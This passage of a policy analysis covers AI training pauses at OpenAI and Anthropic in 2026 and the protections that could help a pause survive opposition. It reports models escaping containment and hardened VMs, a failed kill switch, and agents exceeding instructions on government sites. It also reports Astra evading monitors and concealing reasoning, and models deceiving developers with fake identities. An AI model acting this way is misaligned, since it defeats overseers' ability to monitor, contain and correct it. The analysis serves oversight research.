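| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It gave a figure only for monitoring, in which other AI systems watch what a model does and how it reasons. Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the inference it covered (inference is running a model rather than adjusting it). If monitored inference made up half of a training run's computing, the run would need about a tenth more computing overall. Experts told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that the computing needed to investigate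 the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

These sums are small for a company that was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a trillion-dollar valuation. The lost time probably mattered more, because OpenAI was counting on sales to companies that wanted to defend themselves against hackers. A spokesperson said Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

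### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* was only partly right to present the slowdown as something the Preparedness Framework required, and so was Forlini, who wrote that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing.

In some ways OpenAI did more than its rule required. The two-week pause followed a breach by models that the company had not rated Critical. In August it also acted when Astra might have reached the threshold, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had.

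Some training of Astra itself, however, continued in August because it met the new security rules, although a rule to "halt further development" seems to require stopping all training of the model. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt lasts only until it has specified safeguards, and that it listed its new controls in the same announcement as the finding. On that reading, the duty ended the day it began, and anything OpenAI paused afterwards was paused voluntarily.

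OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. This formal finding did not stop training or release. OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run, and it announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI may have needed the weeks before the finding to finish its tests, but a company that can slow down on suspicion and rate the model later never has to obey the rule in its strict form.

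OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed to go beyond the current framework and would "evolve" it to cover training and release together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described this as a rewrite. As of early December OpenAI is not known to have published one, so the old text still applies. A new version could make the company's voluntary steps mandatory, for example by requiring a pause after any serious escape. It could also require only a partial halt like the one in August, which would make a full halt harder to demand next time.

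### Who judged that training could resume

OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. On 18 August it said the largest run would wait for "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models act as their developers intend. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, and it restarted the run ten days later.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings on 26 August. According to Nolan, Redwood attributed the behaviour to the pursuit of high scores and not to a longer-term scheme. But OpenAI did not say that either group had to approve the restart, and its August announcements about the pause did not mention its Safety and Security Committee.

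Even inside OpenAI, it had apparently been unclear who had the authority to stop work. After the breach, the company promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". Under one new procedure, when the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't have to prove that anything dangerous is happening. This power resembles the cord that workers pull to stop Toyota's production line, and staff may use it often enough for executives to get used to interruptions.

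The evidence for releasing Astra came largely from OpenAI's own tests. One test tempted models to cheat as they had in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. Monitoring had therefore become less reliable just as OpenAI began to depend on it more, since the company had based its plans for more capable models on monitoring, alignment and security.

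Then on 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. These findings suggest that an outside judge with its own tests might have held the model back longer, though they do not prove that OpenAI misjudged Astra, because different tests can give different results.

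### A second halt after four weeks

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, and that the kill switch failed. A faulty switch can leave an overseer as powerless as OpenAI's board was in 2023, when staff did not cooperate with it.

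The escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. It is unclear whether this environment was supposed to meet the standards OpenAI set in August. Either those standards left a gap or the company was still training some models without them.

OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Condon reports that the agents found keys for retrieving Department of Education data and reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, although all the information they gathered was apparently public. TechSpot instead links the pause to the escape, citing OpenAI's incident report.

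This time OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. Confidence is an even vaguer condition than evidence of alignment, but the company published more about how it had met this one. On 23 October it said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

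OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. In August OpenAI had mostly listed new controls. Two months later it also disclosed weaknesses it had found in its own defences, although it still decided by itself when those defences were good enough.

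### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. It had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson called the combination potentially dangerous, since a model that exceeds its instructions and then hides it is hard to catch.

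Jain's explanation doesn't settle whether the Safety and Security Committee had any part in the decision. OpenAI cancelled the model one day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Executives who cared only about sales would probably have gone ahead.

Withholding a model disrupts a company less than pausing its training, because research can continue. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers did not wait long for a successor. OpenAI had set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so it could also decide when the next version met it. To tell whether the company had fixed the faults or relaxed the standard, an outsider would need to run the same tests on both versions, and only OpenAI could provide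 GPT-6.1.

### Anthropic's answer

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its two-week pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to Axios, the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. It argued that the safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The pause was therefore probably still in effect, or had only just ended, when Anthropic said in a published report that a pause was unnecessary.

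The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant that its policy, as narrowed in February, did not require a pause. Oddly, Anthropic paused within six months of dropping a promise that it is not known to have ever acted on. As at OpenAI, a serious incident seems to have influenced Anthropic more than the rule did.

Anthropic had also relied on restricting access, as when it reserved Mythos for selected organisations. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" when it launched the safer public version in June. In September, OpenAI began releasing Astra, starting with businesses. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to the restricted release of Mythos. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, including the US government.

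Restricted access makes it harder for criminals to misuse a model, but it can't replace a pause when the danger arises in the developer's own tests, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

### Resumption or retreat?

Ending a pause is a reversal if it happens because investors or customers lose patience, but not if the pause's conditions have been met. The company may give the same explanation in both cases. OpenAI's pauses mostly seem to have ended because their conditions were met. Nobody is known to have openly demanded that OpenAI resume. It restarted its work in stages, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller runs although it was about to release Astra.

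Pressure could still have shortened the August pause. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic, both companies were preparing to sell shares, and the conditions for restarting were loose enough that executives could meet them whenever they needed to. The escape in September suggests that they resumed too early, perhaps out of impatience, or perhaps because they misjudged how well they could contain their models, as staff had when they rebuilt the server in July.

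The length of OpenAI's next pause, in the autumn, counts slightly in the company's favour. About four weeks passed before it announced that training had resumed, and we would expect a short pause if pressure to resume had been the main influence.

Management chose to make these pauses, so they were not contested uses of an oversight power. Suppose that ten danger signs appear over several years, and executives pause for the six they think justify it and carry on after the other four. Someone who counted only the pauses would find that all six went smoothly, but would miss the four cases where an overseer would have been needed.

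The pauses showed that OpenAI could survive stopping large training runs. An executive who resists a halt by the Safety and Security Committee will find it harder to argue that a few weeks' delay would ruin the company. But the committee's members still don't know whether staff and investors would accept a halt that Altman opposed.

### Who might support an imposed pause

Judging by public reactions, employees seem more willing to take an overseer's side than they were in 2023. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter and added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

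Several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, Altman had a practical reason to pause, largely unrelated to the written rule. The threat of resignations, which defeated the board in 2023, may have favoured caution this time.

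Signing the letter did not put employees in conflict with their leaders, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. She takes pacing to mean that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

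Jackson credited OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 but argued that no private company should make such decisions alone. He pointed out that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and that when one developer is careful, the others get a chance to catch up. He expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a way to make the technology sound powerful and attract investors, but he found this unconvincing, partly because investors already seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

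The US government offered little support for a compulsory pause. A White House official said only that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra. After the second halt, President Trump told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. If an overseer ordered a halt against management's wishes, executives would probably quote Trump to oppose it.

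Other officials were more willing to act. Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face attack, including any notes its agents had left for later versions of themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The order may help them establish what happened, but it did not stop any training.

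Customers and investors are the least promising allies. Executives who didn't want to pause could cite users' threats to leave over GPT-6.1 as a reason to refuse, and make the same argument to their staff, many of whom own shares.

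## Which protections could help a pause commitment survive a contested use

Executives who want to end a pause can rewrite the rule behind it, replace the people who ordered it, dispute the danger, or wait until departing staff and advancing rivals make the pause too damaging to continue. A protection against one of these tactics may not stop the others. Nobody could outvote OpenAI's directors in 2023, for example, but they gave way when most of the staff threatened to leave.

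### Entrenchment: Anthropic's trust

Entrenchment keeps the power to order a pause with people whom executives and investors can't replace. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to do this. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested". They hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. If those directors ordered a pause, shareholders could not vote them out.

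The seven co-founders will also have a special share. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). It lapses after their joint holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The founders' share shields the board from the stock market, but it also gives Amodei and his co-founders more votes than all public investors combined. Other employees' shares will carry votes on only a few matters, so staff who opposed a halt would still have to rely on threatening to leave.

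The trust's majority on the board also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the share offering. The trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had voted for a halt and the other three against it, Amodei would have decided whether to halt his own company. The trust also had a vacancy among its trustees that month, with four in place.

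Stockholders may also be able to change the trust itself. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority could do so, and the required majority would grow over time. An online post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that they would not need the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. If the founders' special share counts towards the majority, investors can't overrule the trust without the founders. But a halt that both groups opposed could still be overruled.

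Even a secure trust protects the overseers but not the pause commitment itself. The trust could not veto Anthropic's decision to drop its general pause commitment in February 2026. The trustees could respond to such a decision by replacing directors, but nobody can make them.

### Legal force: California and New York

A law can make it harder for a company to ignore its own rule or change it quietly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It built on SB 53, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety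 Pact*.

Neither law lets an official order a pause. If a developer's published framework contains a pause rule, ignoring it is a violation, but the developer can remove the rule first and explain why. SB 53 did not give Anthropic's promise even this protection, because the company kept the promise in a separate, voluntary policy.

The fines are also small. The computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost OpenAI several times California's maximum fine for one violation. The fine alone would not deter a developer that expects a two-month delay to cost $200 million.

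The duty to publish reasons may do more to deter a company from removing a pause rule in the middle of a dispute. Employees, journalists and state officials could compare the published explanation with what the company said before. Critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex release used OpenAI's written criteria in much the same way. The law can therefore give an overseer's supporters the common standard they need, as long as the pause rule is in the document the law covers.

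### Outside evidence: OpenAI's embedded assessors

When a committee and its executives disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the executives usually have more of the evidence. Independent assessors working inside the company can reduce that advantage. They also make it harder for executives to end a pause by announcing that the problem is fixed.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let in four outside groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. METR sets its own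 priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

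OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee therefore does not have to rely only on what executives choose to pass on.

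Apollo faces similar limits. Under its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

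Altman had promised access like that of employees, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

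The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter most in a dispute over a pause. A halt during training would probably concern a model OpenAI had not released. Transluce could tell the committee that such a model was dangerous, but could not show its evidence to the employees whose support the committee would need.

Other developers may soon have outside auditors. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law to require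 third-party safety auditors.

### Joint action: a pause that rivals share

The most tempting argument against a pause is that a rival will take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each developer gains more by racing, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3.

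An agreement can give developers a reason to slow down if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Suppose a developer caught racing loses 5. Each developer gains only 1 more by racing than by slowing down, so slowing down is the better choice if the chance of being caught is above one in five. Without someone to check, that chance might be far lower, and each developer would also have reason to suspect the other.

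The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026 asked for preparations for an agreement to slow AI development, but did not call for a slowdown yet. The statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that the world still lacks "the technical and governance tools" to slow all the leading developers together. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), experts explain that companies want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

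On 3 September five state lawmakers, including the lead sponsors of the California and New York laws, asked developers not to wait for the federal government. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they proposed a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. They did not specify what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or what would happen to a company that cheated. By early December no developers were publicly known to have agreed to such a framework.

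Employee support for the July statement was widespread, but the share who signed was small. Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 350 signatories at OpenAI, about 3 per cent of the people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn. By contrast, more than 90 per cent of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The comparison is imperfect because organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people in 2026, but it suggests that a committee could not count on most employees to defend a halt.

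Critics doubted that the companies needed help to slow down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "They could just stop." The companies could use the game above to answer him, but not to answer the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American developers slowed down. An agreement among American companies would remove the threat from their nearest rivals, but executives could still cite Chinese rivals as a reason not to pause.

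### Small steps and rehearsed stops

An overseer can also make a halt less frightening by starting with a short one, practising it beforehand and writing down what will end it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is a small step of this kind. A kill switch failed during the September escape, and a drill might have exposed the fault beforehand.

Written restart conditions guard against another kind of reversal, in which executives end a halt in return for vague promises. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August after asking itself for "more evidence of alignment". A stricter condition might require outside assessors to give the model a chance to break out in each of 300 independent trials and find no attempts. A model that tried to break out in 1 per cent of such trials would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

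The rule should also say what happens if nobody reaches a decision. If a halt expires after 60 days unless the committee renews it, executives can outlast it by delaying the tests. If the halt instead continues until the model meets the conditions, executives have a reason to finish the tests.

A numerical condition can still mislead, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass all 300 trials. Astra often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation. Meta's record with its Oversight Board also suggests that small halts may not prepare a company for large ones.

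### A 60-day halt, with and without protection

This hypothetical scenario illustrates an argument and is not evidence for it. A model escapes from a developer's test environment, and the safety committee orders a 60-day halt to training. Management objects on the second day. By the end of the first week, half the researchers have threatened to leave, and on the tenth day a rival launches a stronger model. In this example, each day of the halt does the company one unit of harm, and an open fight with the committee would do ten through bad publicity and lost staff. Management therefore gains by fighting if it thinks it has a better than one-in-six chance of ending the halt at once.

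**With no protection,** the pause is much more likely to be overturned, because the board appoints the committee and can overrule it. After the rival's launch, directors decide that the committee has misjudged the risk. Training resumes in the second week, and the members who voted for the halt lose their seats, which makes the next committee unlikely to order another.

With entrenchment added, the board can't overrule or replace the committee's members, but management can still wait as employees begin to resign. Although the committee can legally continue the halt, it sees the company losing the people who could repair the model. In the third or fourth week, it lifts the halt in return for a promise of better safeguards. The members keep their seats, but executives have learned that waiting can get a halt lifted.

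**Adding legal force** puts the pause rule in a framework that the company must publish and follow. Management can't restart training on its own, and if it persuades the board to rewrite the rule, it must explain the change publicly. Management would probably rather press the committee for a trade. The halt lasts somewhat longer, and the trade is more specific because state officials may read it. The law doesn't stop researchers from leaving.

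**With outside evidence added,** the assessors confirm in the third week that the model escaped deliberately and could do so again. If they can tell only the committee, its members become more confident, but the staff still hear mainly from management. If they can publish, some researchers who had threatened to leave change their minds, which divides the staff and makes the threat of mass resignation much weaker. The outcome is now uncertain, because the rival is still gaining customers and hiring.

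**With joint action added,** the rival has agreed to a verified standard and can't launch a comparable model until it passes the same tests. Researchers who want to continue the risky work can't easily do it there, and management loses its best argument. This changes the scenario more than any other addition because the rival was the source of both the commercial pressure and the threat to leave, but it helps only if the rival that matters has joined.

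With graded steps added, the committee begins with a seven-day halt that staff have rehearsed. Management would lose 10 by fighting it and save only 7, so fighting would not be worthwhile even if management were certain to win. When the committee extends the halt on the eighth day, it has a week of investigation results and conditions for restarting that are already in writing. Management may object to the remaining 53 days, but it has to argue that the model meets the conditions or that the conditions are wrong. The halt could end before day 60, or last longer, without anyone having backed down.

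Management might anticipate the last step and fight the seven-day halt because it expects an extension. How useful each protection looks also depends on the order in which they are added. Entrenchment alone mostly changes who announces the retreat from the pause. Published evidence would help even a committee with no entrenchment, because staff would know why its members lost their seats.

### What the protections would cost

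Some halts will be mistakes. Suppose that one in 20 models is dangerous, and that a test detects 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. The test then flags 14 per cent of all models, and about two thirds of those are safe. If each warning leads to a 60-day halt, the average model loses 8.4 days. Suppose instead that each warning leads to a seven-day halt, during which a second check clears nine tenths of the safe models and none of the dangerous ones. If only the models that aren't cleared stay halted for the full 60 days, the average loss falls to 3.9 days. Graded steps therefore reduce the time lost to false alarms as well as the resistance to halts. But if the second check wrongly cleared a dangerous model, the harm could far outweigh the benefit of the days saved.

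Entrenching a rule makes its mistakes harder to correct. Even people who criticised Anthropic for dropping its pause rule thought the old rule was unworkable, and the company would have been worse off if it had been unable to change the rule. One compromise would be to delay changes, so that a company could not rewrite a pause rule during a pause. Belgium's rules for amending its constitution have a similar effect. An AI developer would need a much shorter delay because its tests can become outdated within months.

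Assessors may become reluctant to offend the company that lets them in. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in 2027 on terms the two have not settled. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. OpenAI's protocol provides for cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, but OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who work on site. Under its September principles, OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but in a dispute over a halt it could keep the evidence from staff until the dispute was over. Assessors would be more independent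 if a regulator or an industry fund chose and paid them.

Joint action creates a legal problem because competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, also expected antitrust problems. Critics of such statements suspect that large developers want rules that would keep smaller rivals out.

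Developers could more easily defend an agreement to share test methods and let an outside body verify the results, as long as they didn't discuss prices, customers or launch dates. A promise not to hire researchers who leave a rival during a halt would help the committee in the scenario, but it would restrict workers' choices and probably break antitrust law. A letter from five state lawmakers can't exempt anyone from federal antitrust law. Congress could, and a pause required by the federal government would carry less legal risk for the companies, but President Trump has said he does not want the country to slow down.
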